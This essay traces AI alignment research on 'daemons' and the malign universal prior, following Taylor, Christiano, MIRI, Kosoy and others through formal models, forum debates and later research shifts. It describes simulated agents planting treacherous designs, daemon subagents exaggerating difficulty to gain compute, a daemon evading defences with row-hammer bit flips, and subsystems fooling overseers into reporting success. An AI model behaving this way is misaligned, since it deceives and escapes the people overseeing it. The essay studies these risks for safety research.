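In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, which Taylor described as mostly a restatement of Christiano's points, an agent wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets directly, or it can simulate an alien civilization and ask the aliens for a design. If nearly anyone in the agent's position would need a working rocket, whatever their final goals, then aliens who hope to use that position themselves will want to supply a design that works. But they might design the rocket to carry robots that pursue alien values once it arrives.

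The agent might reasonably think the aliens are better than it is at designing rockets, and that asking them gives it the best chance of reaching Neptune. Taylor thought people with extremely powerful computers could be in a similar position, because their easiest way to solve mathematical problems might be to run an AI that did not share their values.

Taylor found it odd that this agent believes it would do better by thinking about aliens who think about rockets than by thinking about rockets itself. The aliens exist only as a calculation the agent is carrying out, so the agent has already done all the work behind their rocket design.

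### A working design that is hard to find

Taylor built a small formal model to answer this. Call the agent A and the simulated civilization B. For a rocket design r, written as a string of bits, S(r) measures how successful the rocket is at reaching Neptune and T(r) measures how treacherous it is. A cares more about getting a successful rocket at all than about avoiding a treacherous one, while B wants treachery. These utilities, for example, fit that description:

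A's utility = 2S(r) − T(r)

B's utility = 2S(r) + T(r)

A observes a string X and B observes a different string, Y. Logical expressions define both strings, so someone with unlimited time could calculate them without looking at the outside world. B uses Y to compute a message, m(Y). A learns the message by simulating B and then chooses a design.

Suppose first that A can also observe Y. A then learns nothing new from the message, since B computed it from Y. A can ignore the message and pick whichever design is best by A's own utility, given X and Y, which leaves B no way to manipulate A.

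The result is different if A can't observe Y and good designs are hard to find. Taylor's example uses a hash function, which turns any string into a scrambled string of fixed length. With a good hash function, the only practical way to find an input whose hash has some unusual feature is to keep trying inputs. Let S(r) be 1 if the hash of r starts with 100 zeros, and 0 otherwise. Let T(r) be the first bit of r itself. X contains no information. Y contains two working designs, r₀, which starts with 0 and is harmless, and r₁, which starts with 1 and is treacherous. (Taylor specifies the first such pair in alphabetical order, which makes Y a definite mathematical fact.)

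On its own, A would need about 2^100 attempts to find a working design. At a billion attempts per second, that would take around 40 trillion years. Checking a design that someone else has found requires applying the hash function once.

| Design | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Works, harmless (r₀) | 2 | 2 |
| Works, treacherous (r₁) | 1 | 3 |
| Fails, starts with 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails, starts with 1 | −1 | 1 |

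B sends r₁. A checks that its hash starts with 100 zeros and accepts it, because a treacherous rocket that works is worth 1 to A and the best it can realistically find alone is worth 0. A knows that the rocket is treacherous because it can read the first bit. But it can't fix the design by changing that bit to 0, because this would scramble the hash and the new design would have only a 1 in 2^100 chance of working. If A had been able to read Y, it would have chosen r₀ and got 2.

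Taylor's result assumes that both agents follow causal decision theory, under which an agent chooses the action with the best effects while treating the other agent's choice as fixed. A could do better if it could commit in advance to rejecting every design that starts with 1. B would then send r₀, which is worth 2 to B, because otherwise A would build nothing useful. But B might also commit to sending only r₁. They would then be bargaining, and the model doesn't determine which agent would give way.

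The outcome also depends on how much treachery lowers A's utility. If it lowered it by three units instead of one, r₁ would be worth −1 to A, and A would refuse it. B would then have to send the harmless design or find a kind of treachery that A could not detect.

### Traders who know first

A accepts a bad design only because B knows something A doesn't, which Taylor thought was a strange assumption to make about an ideal agent. Since A is running the simulation, it should in principle be able to learn every logical fact that B knows. Researchers working on informed oversight similarly hoped that an overseer could find out what the system it was judging knew.

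The logical inductor, MIRI's best method at the time for handling mathematical uncertainty, did not meet this ideal. In its market, a share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 30 per cent. Taylor points out that some trading programs have information about computations before the inductor does. At first, the inductor can use that information only through the programs' trades.

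Suppose the market has to price the statement that a certain long calculation ends in a 7. Nobody has finished the calculation, so the price is 10 cents. One trader then finishes it, sees a 7, and buys until the price is 95 cents. The inductor now has a much better probability, but that probability came from the trader's bid, without the calculation behind it, just as A got its rocket from B's message. The trader has also made money, which gives it more influence over later prices. A trader with an agenda could keep making good trades until a price was about to guide an important decision, then spend part of its money pushing that price the wrong way. It would lose that money once the truth came out, as Christiano's simulated agents lose weight when they mislead their user.

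Taylor suggested that researchers might be able to design an algorithm that updates on every logical fact computed while it runs. Its subagents would then know nothing that the whole system did not. This would be impossible only if simulating agents with different values were the most efficient way to learn some facts unrelated to those agents, and the system could not update on the agents' thoughts directly. Taylor noted that this would be an interesting failure of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence.

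### What it costs to read a subagent's mind

A commenter on the post described a less exotic situation in which an agent might know less than its own subroutine. Suppose an ideal method takes about 2^n steps to solve a problem of size n, while a method the agent only partly understands takes about n² steps and gives nearly the same answers, with a small bias of unknown direction. For a problem of size 100, the fast method takes about 10,000 steps, while the ideal one takes about 10^30, which is more than the agent can run. It might be sensible for the agent to treat the fast method as a presumed enemy that knows things the agent doesn't, and to use its answers with care.

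The reply was that it would be weird for an approximation to know logical facts that the agent did not. The agent must have some reason to believe that the fast method approximates the ideal one, and that reason might let it learn the same facts. The commenter thought this likely, but added that learning them might take a similarly unreasonable amount of time. Pulling the information out of the subagents and into the whole inductor was probably possible, but would conflict with making the inductor run efficiently.

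The commenter offered this only as an intuition and alluded to P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. The hash example relies on finding an answer being harder than checking it. If A could quickly solve everything it could check, it would find a harmless rocket by itself and would not need B.

This objection seriously weakens the first post's reassurance. A is simulating B, so Y must be somewhere in A's memory, but A can use Y only if it can recognize what Y means. B might store Y in a scrambled form that only B's code can read. A daemon could even be cryptographically obfuscated, as Christiano noted in *Open question* (2018), which asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon.

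### An immune system

Taylor's second post came out of a conversation with Garrabrant, Critch and two others, and a separate one with Christiano. Taylor still thought an ideal agent could sometimes protect itself by updating on what its subagents had observed, but now doubted that this worked in general. Taylor thought a maximally efficient agent would probably have daemons and would spend some of its resources on an "immune system" to keep them under control.

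Taylor's rough picture of such an agent is a tree, with the overall goal at the top and subagents with narrower goals below it, which have subagents of their own. To get a rocket to Neptune, for example, one subagent might be responsible for the engine, and a subagent under it for the fuel pump. The goal passed down at each step may be corrupted, and a subagent with a corrupted goal is a daemon. The pump subagent might come to want more computing time and find that it gets more by exaggerating how difficult pumps are.

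How bad this is depends on whether competing agents have the same problem. Taylor compared it to cancer in whales. A cancer can take over a whale, but the cancer then fails to gather food and would need defences against cancers of its own. Any organism that could do what whales do, such as finding food and surviving in the sea, would have to devote some resources to fighting cancer. So cancer does not put whales at a particular disadvantage against other creatures that might replace them.

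The comparison applies to AI because the researchers were judging AI systems against rival systems. *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user’s behalf* cites Christiano's proposal to compare agents with different values by how well they achieve the subgoals they share, such as gaining resources. If AIs that serve their users and AIs that don't all have to use a tenth of their computing power to fight daemons, neither group gains an advantage.

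Taylor also tentatively argued that some defence must be compatible with full efficiency. If daemons take over an AI, they must either have effective defences of their own or lose control to further daemons. Unless this goes on forever, it ends with an agent that has effective defences, so such an agent can exist. Taylor admitted that the argument was not very formal. It also does not show whose goals the final agent would have, and they could be a daemon's rather than the original AI's.

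### Defences against the wrong attacks

An immune system protects an agent's goals only against the kinds of attack it was built to stop. Taylor thought this would be a problem for agents with "platonic" goals, which concern only a mathematical world. For example, designers might give an agent the goal of maximizing some quantity inside an idealized computer, and then run the agent on a real one. Real memory chips are vulnerable to an attack called row hammer, in which a program reads one row of memory so often that bits flip in the rows next to it. This can't happen in the idealized computer, so the agent would see no reason to guard against it.

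The agent would still have an immune system. For instance, it would watch for subagents corrupted by errors in its own approximations, because those errors can occur in the world it cares about. But a daemon that learned to flip bits in neighbouring memory could get past all its defences. Unlike an ordinary hardware fault, which is random, the daemon would choose the bit that helped it most.

Taylor noted a partial answer. Efficient reasoning about mathematics usually involves learning from experience, as a logical inductor does, and an agent that learned this way might discover the faults in its hardware. Taylor also mentioned, but did not develop, the idea of giving the agent a general aim of having little effect on anything, including the physical world that its designers had failed to specify.

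### Security at every level

Designers might also accept some loss of efficiency in return for better defences. The loss would be modest if it happened once, but Taylor worried that it would recur at every level of the tree.

Taylor used human society as an illustration. Suppose the world spends 10 per cent more on security so that no nation can take it over. Each nation spends 10 per cent more to guard against its cities, each city does the same to guard against individuals, and so on down to the organelles inside a cell. These increases compound because each level also pays for the security of everything below it. With ten levels, the total cost is 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times the original.

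The number of levels grows with the size of the system. If every agent in the tree has ten subagents, ten levels are enough for ten billion agents at the bottom, and twenty levels are enough for ten billion times as many. At twenty levels the system needs 6.7 times the original resources, and at fifty levels about 117 times. If security added 1 per cent at each level instead of 10, ten levels would add only about 10 per cent. But for any fixed percentage, a large enough system will exceed any limit on overhead that its designers set in advance.

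Taylor was unsure how realistic this "fractal" model was, but thought it would be an obstacle to any formal analysis of alignment as long as it remained plausible. A proof that an aligned AI can keep up with its rivals at every scale would first have to show that its security overhead does not multiply in this way.

One commenter doubted the premise, thinking it more likely that a well-constructed mind does not develop sophisticated daemons. The commenter argued that low-level systems in the human brain, such as those that process vision, never seem to attempt a takeover, and that it would be silly to call optical illusions the work of daemons. This is a fair point about systems that do one narrow job, but it is less reassuring about the subagents in Taylor's tree, which have to plan and pursue goals to be useful to the agents above them.

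### Daemons all the way down

Taylor's argument that an effective defence exists assumed that the chain of takeovers ends somewhere. In another reply, someone wrote that it was fairly plausible that the chain never ends, and that it is "daemons all the way down". This was almost certainly Christiano. The writer recalled giving by far the lowest probability in an Arbital poll on the orthogonality thesis a few years earlier and being surprised by how confident the others were, and Christiano (2015) had told the voters the same thing in a comment on Arbital's page about the thesis.

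On this view, a sophisticated daemon accepts that it will sometimes lose control to daemons of its own, because it gains as much on average by overthrowing the agents above it. A defector could upset this arrangement by building an immune system, which would let it take over others without being taken over itself. But immune systems use up resources. If competition inside the agent is fierce enough, and security takes more resources as complexity grows, as in the fractal model, defectors lose to faster rivals that have no immune system.

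Efficient agents would then end up with values that had little to do with the goals their designers gave them. Christiano expected such agents to pursue a "grand bargain" among whatever values efficient daemons tend to have, and values like ours would not have a large share in it. People could not prevent this directly, but they might do so indirectly by refusing to build an efficient but daemon-prone agent until they had confirmed that daemons with those values would give them enough in return. Christiano called this idea radically confusing and thought humans were unlikely to sort it out.

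How far this would refute the orthogonality thesis depends on which of the two forms in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* is meant. The weak form holds that for any goal that is feasible to pursue, some possible agent pursues it. Daemons do not threaten this form, since an agent with a resource-intensive immune system still counts. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted or inefficient, so pursuing a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Arbital accepts that the thesis would be in doubt if agents with most goals faced some special difficulty in continuing to pursue them. Christiano's scenario has this difficulty, because agents that already served the grand bargain could do without the defences, while all others would have to spend resources on them or lose their goals.

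Christiano's objection in 2015 had also been about efficiency. He thought that agents with unlimited computing power could probably have any goal, but that voters could infer little from this about agents that have to use limited resources well. He called 99 per cent confidence in the thesis "clearly crazy" if the thesis was about these limited agents. He also thought that if orthogonality failed, it was much more likely to fail for human values than for a simple goal such as making paperclips. Yudkowsky asked whether it would be enough for a paperclip-making AI to think 95 per cent as efficiently as any other agent. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, in which the efficiency gap shrinks towards zero as systems become more sophisticated.

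He did not think a gap of 5 per cent would matter much in practice. In his example, two projects race to take over the world, and luck typically makes a project's productivity twice or half what one would expect. A project with a 5 per cent handicap still wins about 48 per cent of the time. By the same arithmetic, an AI whose defences made it 2.6 times less productive than an undefended rival would win about one race in six.

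In his reply on daemons, Christiano wrote that even if the overhead of security did grow with complexity, it was quite unlikely to be high enough to cause people an unrecoverable problem in the near term. But he thought such growth would rule out any proof that an aligned AI could match its rivals at every scale. He had explained in 2015 that he cared about such a strict standard because it is easy to argue sloppily that one approach to AI is 10 per cent as effective as another when the true figure is 0.0001 per cent.

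## 2017 to 2018: how MIRI researchers' views changed

In the posts on daemons, Taylor asked what an ideal agent would be like. That same winter, Taylor put the malign prior to a more practical use, helping to explain why Christiano and MIRI were doing such different research despite agreeing about most of the dangers.

Taylor's account of the disagreement was on the forum by mid-February 2017, when MIRI mentioned it in a newsletter. Christiano wanted to align "messy" AI, meaning systems produced by brute-force search or gradient descent (the usual way of training neural networks), while MIRI wanted to develop "principled" AI based on theories similar to Bayesian probability. Taylor put MIRI in quotation marks because its staff held differing opinions, and used the name for the views of Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Nate Soares, the institute's executive director.

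### The tenth intuition

Taylor listed 18 intuitions and tried to convey why someone might find each compelling. Both sides shared four of them. They agreed, for example, that a very intelligent agent can have a silly goal, and that advanced agents will by default gather resources and deceive their operators.

MIRI's side hoped that intelligence, confusing as it is, has a simple algorithm behind it. Taylor's example was minimax, a rule for playing games that picks the move with the best worst-case outcome. People don't play chess this way, but they can follow why a minimax program makes its moves. They can't follow a neural network trained to predict mathematics in the same way. Whatever it does about logical uncertainty is somewhere in its weights, so its designers understand the problem no better than before.

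According to Taylor, Christiano suspected that good reasoning might be as messy in its details as biology. The success of deep learning was some evidence for this. He also thought that most technical problems are either tractable or impossible for a reason that someone can state, so he looked for both solutions and obstructions. Because of this approach, his programme made him look more optimistic than he was.

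The tenth intuition, which Taylor placed on MIRI's side, is that simple rules of reasoning generalize even to questions whose answers nobody can check, such as those about distant galaxies. Taylor used Christiano's argument to show that a brute-force search for such rules can return agents with their own goals. Solomonoff induction is the extreme case of such a search. An aligned AI would have to compete with the products of these searches, so its designers need another way to find the same rules.

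An early wording of the point used Earth as an analogy. Considered as a single agent, Earth reached the moon, but only because the humans on it did the reasoning, and their values were more or less random. Someone searching for a planet that could reach its moon would also get the planet's inhabitants.

Taylor reported that Christiano mostly agreed with this intuition and favoured an agent foundations approach to the problem it raised, although his version would have differed a good deal from MIRI's agenda. Taylor called this convergence "a great deal of progress" in the overall disagreement, but admitted not quite understanding how Christiano meant to proceed.

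Neither side seems to have conceded much. Christiano had supplied the argument about the universal prior himself, and MIRI had always wanted a theory of good reasoning. They had found a problem that both programmes needed to solve. Taylor suggested that foundations research could produce an impractically slow algorithm for finding good rules of reasoning, which something like ALBA would then distill into a fast, aligned agent. Taylor acknowledged that this picture was vague.

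### A terminal in a simulated world

One reader didn't follow the tenth intuition, so Taylor spelled it out in the comments with a recipe for building an AI:

1. Collect many games and machine-learning tasks that together seem to demand general intelligence.
2. Search for a short program that takes a large amount of data from the internet and produces a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that does well on many of the tasks.
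3. Run the program on quite different tasks in the real world.

Taylor then described a short program that the search might find. The program simulates a physical world with some randomness in its laws and a computer terminal. If anyone uses the terminal, the program shows them the internet data and takes whatever they type as the policy. If nobody does, it reruns the simulation until somebody does.

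Whoever uses the terminal probably belongs to a civilization, which probably doesn't share human values. Its members can work out from the internet data where their answer is going. They have strong reason to write a policy that passes the tests and later acts against its owners. Taylor thought the chance of getting such a policy was not negligible, "say, more than 1 in 1 billion".

This version leaves out the two hardest steps of Christiano's argument, in which the simulated agents had to guess which parts of their universe the program reads as output and work out which of countless users they were addressing. Taylor's agents find a terminal and receive a description of their users' world, so they need far less luck, though they may lose some secrecy.

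Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simulator takes 200 bits and that one random seed in a billion leads to a civilization that cooperates and passes the tests. Specifying such a seed takes only about 30 more bits, so the whole program takes about 230. An honest program has to contain the rules of good reasoning. A search for the shortest program finds the honest program first if those rules fit into 150 bits, but finds the civilization first if they take 300. The result depends on how simple the rules are, and the tenth intuition is only that they are simple, with no figure given.

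No developer could carry out this search. There are about 1.7 × 10^69 programs of 230 bits, and testing this one alone means simulating physics until intelligent life evolves. The example concerns what an unlimited search would return. Applying it to neural networks requires the further assumption that a practical approximation of that search would share the fault, and Taylor gave no separate argument for that in the comment.

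### Dissent in the thread

Wei Dai was more pessimistic than either side. Dai doubted that people could reliably work out what they value, even with help, because philosophy has no experiments or proofs to keep opinions from diverging. Dai also doubted that an AI aligned with complex human values could keep up with one that had a simple goal, since complexity makes a system harder to design, maintain and secure. Christiano agreed that alignment would take extra work, but saw no reason to assume that it would double the work instead of adding 1 per cent, though he found both plausible.

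Taylor proposed a way to avoid the philosophical problems. An AI could put some people in a secure box with food and housing, acquire as much power as possible, and ask them after 100 years what to do next. Dai objected that rival AIs would try to get manipulative messages into the box and would need to succeed only once. Christiano thought that guarding the people would be no harder than guarding the AI's own hardware. Dai pointed out that an AI, unlike the people in the box, can make copies of itself, check them against one another and move to safer machines.

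Christiano used a small model to argue that aligning AI first would keep much of its value even if unsolved philosophy was likely to ruin the future later. Let P1 be the probability that the world learns to coordinate before AI becomes catastrophic without alignment, and P2 the probability that it does so before the next major hazard. Solving alignment is worth 1 − P1 if there is no later hazard and P2 − P1 if there is one. If P1 is 0.2 and P2 is 0.7, the later hazard reduces the value from 0.8 to 0.5, which is still more than half of the original. In general, at least half the value remains if a world that has failed to coordinate by the first deadline has at least an even chance of doing so by the second. Dai thought an even chance was much too high, partly because he expected unaligned AIs to exploit philosophical confusion instead of joining a pact to wait until humans had resolved it.

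Dai revised his view on one point after a commenter reported that Yudkowsky no longer thought the first advanced AI should try to determine and carry out humanity's considered wishes, and was more optimistic about one built for limited tasks. Dai had known this but forgotten it, and wrote that he and Yudkowsky might disagree much less than it had seemed. He knew of no place where Yudkowsky had explained the change, and nobody in the thread connected it with the universal prior.

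Kosoy thought the choice between messy and principled AI was a false one, because the important question is what researchers can prove about an algorithm, however untidy it is. They could say they had solved alignment only if they had a mathematical theory that defined general AI and alignment and included a proof that a specific algorithm met both definitions. Kosoy would settle for a precise conjecture well supported by evidence, but for nothing looser except in desperate circumstances. Kosoy argued that an AI that can outsmart people will do things they can't foresee, so they need to know in the abstract that none of those things will harm them.

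Christiano argued that there are particular reasons to worry about particular designs, and that for some designs an informal analysis could remove all of those reasons. He denied that every powerful system deserves suspicion until someone proves it safe. His example was a system that people expect to be intelligent only to the extent that it imitates intelligent human behaviour. He thought trouble arises only when a system effectively pursues inhuman goals, and that being able to do difficult tasks is not enough for that. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to build such an imitator, let alone a competitive one.

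Kosoy replied that this system would be merely human, and that a learning algorithm might distort the values of the person it copied. Any AI meant to protect people from hostile AIs would also have to acquire and defend resources.

Christiano's own argument about the universal prior exposes a gap in his example. A learner that searches for the best predictor of a person's answers may find something cleverer than the person, and its intelligence would then come from something other than imitation. Informal analysis of a particular learner might rule this out, but someone would have to do that analysis. Kosoy and Christiano were both continuing views they already held, and neither reported a change of mind in the thread.

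### Reasoning below the top level

Taylor soon published a sequel on why MIRI studied topics such as logical uncertainty and decision theory. The sequel, announced in the same February newsletter, grew out of a conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher from outside MIRI, and a later one with Soares.

Taylor divided a system's reasoning into two levels. Top-level reasoning consists of the algorithms that the designers understand, and subsystem reasoning is whatever reasoning those algorithms produce that the designers don't understand. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, the search through possible moves is top-level reasoning, and whatever the network does to suggest a move is subsystem reasoning. In Solomonoff induction, the top level only compares hypotheses by how well they predict, while the simulated agents do the sophisticated reasoning. Taylor expected these agents to use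 something like naturalized induction and updateless decision theory, which the top level lacks.

MIRI's concern, as Taylor reconstructed it, is that the first AI systems powerful enough to change the world's course will need to be good at choosing actions based on their consequences. On this account, ordinary AI development won't produce this skill at the top level, so it will appear in a subsystem whose goal is in some sense random, and the likely result is a catastrophe.

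One could avoid this conclusion by building only limited AI tools, or by hoping that top-level algorithms stay dominant, as they had in AlphaGo. MIRI hoped to discover the core of good reasoning and build it into the top level. Christiano's programme accepted that the reasoning would happen in a subsystem and tried to align it there. On this view, both programmes respond to the same danger, and the malign prior is its extreme case.

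Soares corrected one part of the account, saying he did not think designers had to understand good reasoning before they could build a powerful AI. He feared that they could succeed without understanding it, and would have been much less worried if they had to understand it first. He expected good reasoning to have a short description, and thought that people who knew the description could arrange for the reasoning to happen in "transparent boxes".

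Cotton-Barratt was most sceptical of the first step, because he thought an AI might do something momentous while reasoning about consequences only within a narrow domain, as AlphaGo does. He also responded to the claim that subsystems come with random goals. His intuition had been that selection would push their goals towards something reasonable, but the example of Solomonoff induction surprised him and made him less sure. This is one of the few occasions when someone said plainly that Christiano's argument had changed their view.

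### Taylor gives up on the machine-learning agenda

By June 2017, Taylor had stopped working on the machine learning agenda that MIRI had launched a year earlier. *June 2017 Newsletter* (Bensinger, 2017) listed Taylor's explanation among the new forum posts.

Progress had been slow on all eight of the agenda's problems. The most concrete work, done with Ryan Carey's help, was on learners that detect when their data leave a question open. This was the approach that had seemed able to handle hypotheses that misbehave only once. In retrospect, Taylor thought it looked like a dead end, but wasn't very confident. Taylor was officially in charge of the agenda but had mostly worked on other things, including logical inductors and the attempt to understand Christiano's disagreement with Yudkowsky, and thought this had probably been a better use of the time.

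Taylor blamed how the problems had been chosen. They had seemed important and plausibly solvable, but nobody had a strong intuition about how to solve them or a clear standard for recognizing a solution. By contrast, researchers on logical uncertainty had felt sure that some method would work in the limit, and they had found one.

The post also records that Taylor had come to see benign induction as philosophically hard as well as mathematically hard, along with the problems of logical uncertainty in limited reasoners and of giving an AI goals about the outside world. Taylor thought that formalizing researchers' current ideas about these subjects would fail because the ideas were confused, and found it difficult to imagine even the premises or conclusion of a useful proof. A few months earlier, Taylor had considered a series of possible repairs to the inductor, each of which led to a new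 problem. That experience probably contributed to the change of view, though the post mentions only a long period of thinking about such questions. The post does not suggest that Taylor had come to doubt that the universal prior is malign.

MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced that Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire had left and that four researchers had joined full time, among them Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat. Taylor's later *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda* applied the same lesson to ALBA, Christiano's plan. Taylor found it plausible that amplification would work and that an overseer could be well enough informed, but thought that a sense of plausibility rarely comes with a model strong enough to generate a proof. Analysing either claim formally would require modelling humans as reasoners with limited computing power, and no existing model was adequate for this.

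Christiano answered that his intuitions were stronger than that. He thought a realistic amount of philosophical progress would allow a theoretical analysis based on plausible empirical assumptions with very good evidence, but he did not expect a fully formal argument. In the same discussion, he said his best guess was that good reasoners need a cognitive immune system, much as Taylor had argued in February.

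### Adversaries inside the agent

MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) describes the institute's turn towards "subsystem alignment" as one of its more significant research shifts that year. It names three pieces of writing behind the shift: Yudkowsky's page on daemons, Christiano's post on the universal prior, and Taylor's post on making induction benign. MIRI also reduced its work on the machine-learning agenda, which had proved less obviously tractable than its other research.

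The results of the shift are harder to determine. MIRI scored its public progress in 2017 out of five in each of its older areas (3 for decision theory, 2 for world-models and 4 for delegation to other agents) but did not score subsystem alignment. It had also kept a growing share of its results private since early 2017.

MIRI (2017) had introduced the new category to donors that December, as part of Scott Garrabrant's division of its research into four areas. MIRI described an AI as possibly consisting of many processes that optimize for different things, any of which may construct others with goals of their own. It proposed limiting the ways in which new optimizers can arise. A copy of the appeal on another forum, *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017), gives the same description under the heading "subagent avoidance". The later name is less restrictive, since one can align a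 subsystem without removing it, but the description did not change, so the new name may not reflect a new opinion.

The appeal also explains the preference for limited tasks, which Dai had found unexplained. MIRI thought that people would need a long, stable period to decide what they wanted from the future, and that an AI able to do a few science and engineering tasks could provide one by ending the immediate danger. Its developers would have to know which problem each part of the system's powerful computation was solving, and they should reject any modification that would make this impossible. A developer who followed this rule could not use the program with the terminal, because strangers do the thinking in it.

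However, MIRI supported the rule with a comparison to secure software, whose builders can explain why it has no unforeseen weaknesses, and did not derive it from the malign prior. MIRI had long wanted to understand an AI from the top down, and Christiano's argument gave it another reason to. It was also still listening to Christiano, and held a workshop on his research agenda that year.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2018) gave the four areas a common theme, that a real agent is part of its world and is made of parts. According to MIRI's online version, one consequence is that there could be adversaries inside the agent as well as outside it. The online version lists benign induction first among the problems this creates.

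Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the general difficulty with a deliberately crude design. One subsystem is designed only to form accurate beliefs, and another uses those beliefs to judge its progress toward a goal. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, it may find it easier to fool the first into reporting success than to succeed, even though neither was given a hostile aim. The simulated agents in the universal prior are a more extreme case, in which part of the predictor has an interest in what the whole predicts. This argument extends the 2016 one to a broader setting, and it does not depend on whether the programs that simulate the agents would be shorter than competing programs.

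### Yudkowsky's challenges to amplification

Yudkowsky wrote a critique of Christiano's plan on 16 March 2018, and MIRI published it on 19 May with Christiano's comments. Yudkowsky's general complaint was that he couldn't see any single way to fill in the plan's details that made all of it work. When Christiano answered one objection, the answer seemed to Yudkowsky to make another difficulty worse.

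Two of the objections bear on the inductive claim behind amplification. Yudkowsky pointed out that a system built from aligned parts need not be aligned, so the step from benign assistants to a benign overseer needs a further assumption. He accepted that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be equally trustworthy. But exact imitation would take a lot of resources, and he did not know how quickly the safety would disappear as the imitation became less exact. A training process that rewards imitation may also produce a model that does something else besides imitating, like the code-checking model in the earlier example, which agreed with its reviewer until it had a reason to lie.

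Christiano agreed that these difficulties were real but said other approaches would face them too. He thought agent foundations would mostly postpone them unless developers planned to avoid large-scale machine learning altogether, which he considered a serious handicap. One commenter doubted that this described MIRI's position. Soares expected any aligned AI to combine ordinary, narrow machine learning with quite different methods. The commenter thought the more important disagreement was about how far the machine-learning tools of 2018 could go. Christiano thought it was important to show that training need not turn out like evolution, which produced organisms that want more than to reproduce, and he expected this to be much easier than Yudkowsky did.

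In 2018, Yudkowsky held the same view of daemons as he had before Christiano's post on the universal prior. His page on the subject was already one of the influences on MIRI. In their exchange, he and Christiano accepted the same list of problems but disagreed about how hard they were.

### Kosoy's physicalist agents

Kosoy went on to develop the kind of mathematical theory requested in the 2017 thread. In a later review of Xu's restatement, Kosoy reduced the attack to three conditions: the AI prefers simple explanations, is clever enough to work out what distant civilizations would want, and is Cartesian.

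The cartesian view is the easiest of these for a designer to give up. Under this view, every hypothesis about the physical world needs a bridge rule to connect it to the AI's observations. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the honest hypothesis's bridge rule took 150 bits to locate the camera. The malign hypotheses have an advantage because their bridge rules take fewer bits.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, removes the need for these rules. Infra-Bayesian agents work with sets of probability distributions and judge a plan by its worst expected result within a set. In the physicalist version, a hypothesis describes both a universe, seen from the outside, and the results of computations. The agent knows its own source code, so it can check whether the universe in a hypothesis runs that code and what the code does there, without first describing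 where to look. Its goals also concern which computations the universe runs, so it doesn't have to define those goals in terms of what it sees.

In the earlier example, removing the 150 bits would put the honest hypothesis ahead of the agents, who needed 117 bits. But a universe in which aliens run copies of the AI's code is still a possible hypothesis, so the theory needs another way to handle what Taylor called simulation warfare, such as through the agent's goals. The theory also describes ideal agents and doesn't include a method for training a neural network.

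Kosoy's opinion of the danger seems to have changed little since 2016, when the first reply on the forum already described the danger as applying to most realistic AI. The remedy, however, developed further. In early 2017, a commenter who was probably Kosoy suggested letting hypotheses refer to the AI's source code to help the correct one compete. Physicalism makes that reference part of the definition of a hypothesis.

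MIRI eventually stopped this line of research. *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, posting as abramdemski, 2024) reported that the institute had eliminated its agent foundations team as part of a change of strategy. The people who had worked on these questions continued to defend Christiano's argument. Wyeth partly accepted it in 2025, in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, and credited conversations at a conference with Demski, Kosoy, Garrabrant and above all Eisenstat, whose slightly different explanation finally persuaded him.

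## 2018 to 2026: how amplification's proponents changed their approach

While MIRI turned to studying agents that are part of their world, Christiano looked for a kind of search that he could prove free of daemons. In *Open question* (2018), he asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon, and guessed that it can't.

### Too much computation

Christiano was fairly sure that daemons are a real problem for Solomonoff induction, and his intuition was that too much computation causes the problem. The universal prior ignores running time, so a short program can simulate a whole universe. A Boolean circuit, by contrast, consists of gates that each combine a few bits into one, and its wiring has no loops, so each gate runs only once per input. A 200-bit program can repeat a step 10^60 times, but a circuit that does the same work needs about 10^60 gates. So the smallest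 circuit for a problem is roughly the one that solves it with the least computation.

Suppose a circuit of a million gates predicts a person's choices, and 20,000 of the gates belong to a daemon that works out whether predicting well still serves its goals. The answer is always yes on the problem the circuit has to solve. Replacing those gates with a fixed "yes" leaves a circuit of 980,000 gates that solves the problem equally well, without a daemon that could decide to stop, so the original circuit was not the smallest.

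Christiano also put the intuition in terms of knowledge. If a daemon solves the problem, some of the gates in its circuit must do the useful thinking, and those gates form a smaller circuit inside the larger one. The agent in Taylor's rocket model could not extract what its simulated aliens knew, but a search for the smallest circuit in effect tries every possible way of extracting such knowledge.

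Christiano saw little intrinsic importance in whether minimal circuits can be daemons, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity, for instance by sharing weights. A proof that minimal circuits are free of daemons would not have made any real system safe, but it would have given him one powerful search that returns no daemons, and he expected the concepts behind it to help with harder cases. He wanted a strong argument that someone had solved alignment, not just a method that seemed to work in practice. A proof that minimal circuits can be daemons would have interested him even more.

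### What counts as a daemon

Christiano thought the most serious difficulty was understanding what the question meant. He hoped that trying to prove something would lead to better definitions.

One commenter considered defining a daemon as a circuit that does more optimization than its problem requires. Suppose the problem is to predict fairly accurately the behaviour of an agent that makes random mistakes. Memorizing the mistakes would take extra gates, so the smallest circuit leaves them out and pursues the agent's goals better than the agent does. This definition makes the circuit a daemon even though it isn't scheming against its user. Another commenter imagined a circuit that looks for a short route through a list of cities by trying every route. If a daemon wants the traveller to start in a certain city, the circuit can try routes starting there first. The traveller will then sometimes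 start in that city, and the change in search order need not require any extra gates.

A third proposal was meant as an outright counterexample. A user trains a circuit to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. The opponent knows the later games will be different, so during training it imitates another player. It chooses that player so that the best reply to them is also the easiest to exploit later. The smallest circuit that predicts the training games contains this imitated player, so the user wins in training and loses afterwards. The example shows that a minimal circuit can mislead its user, although the deception was already present in the training data.

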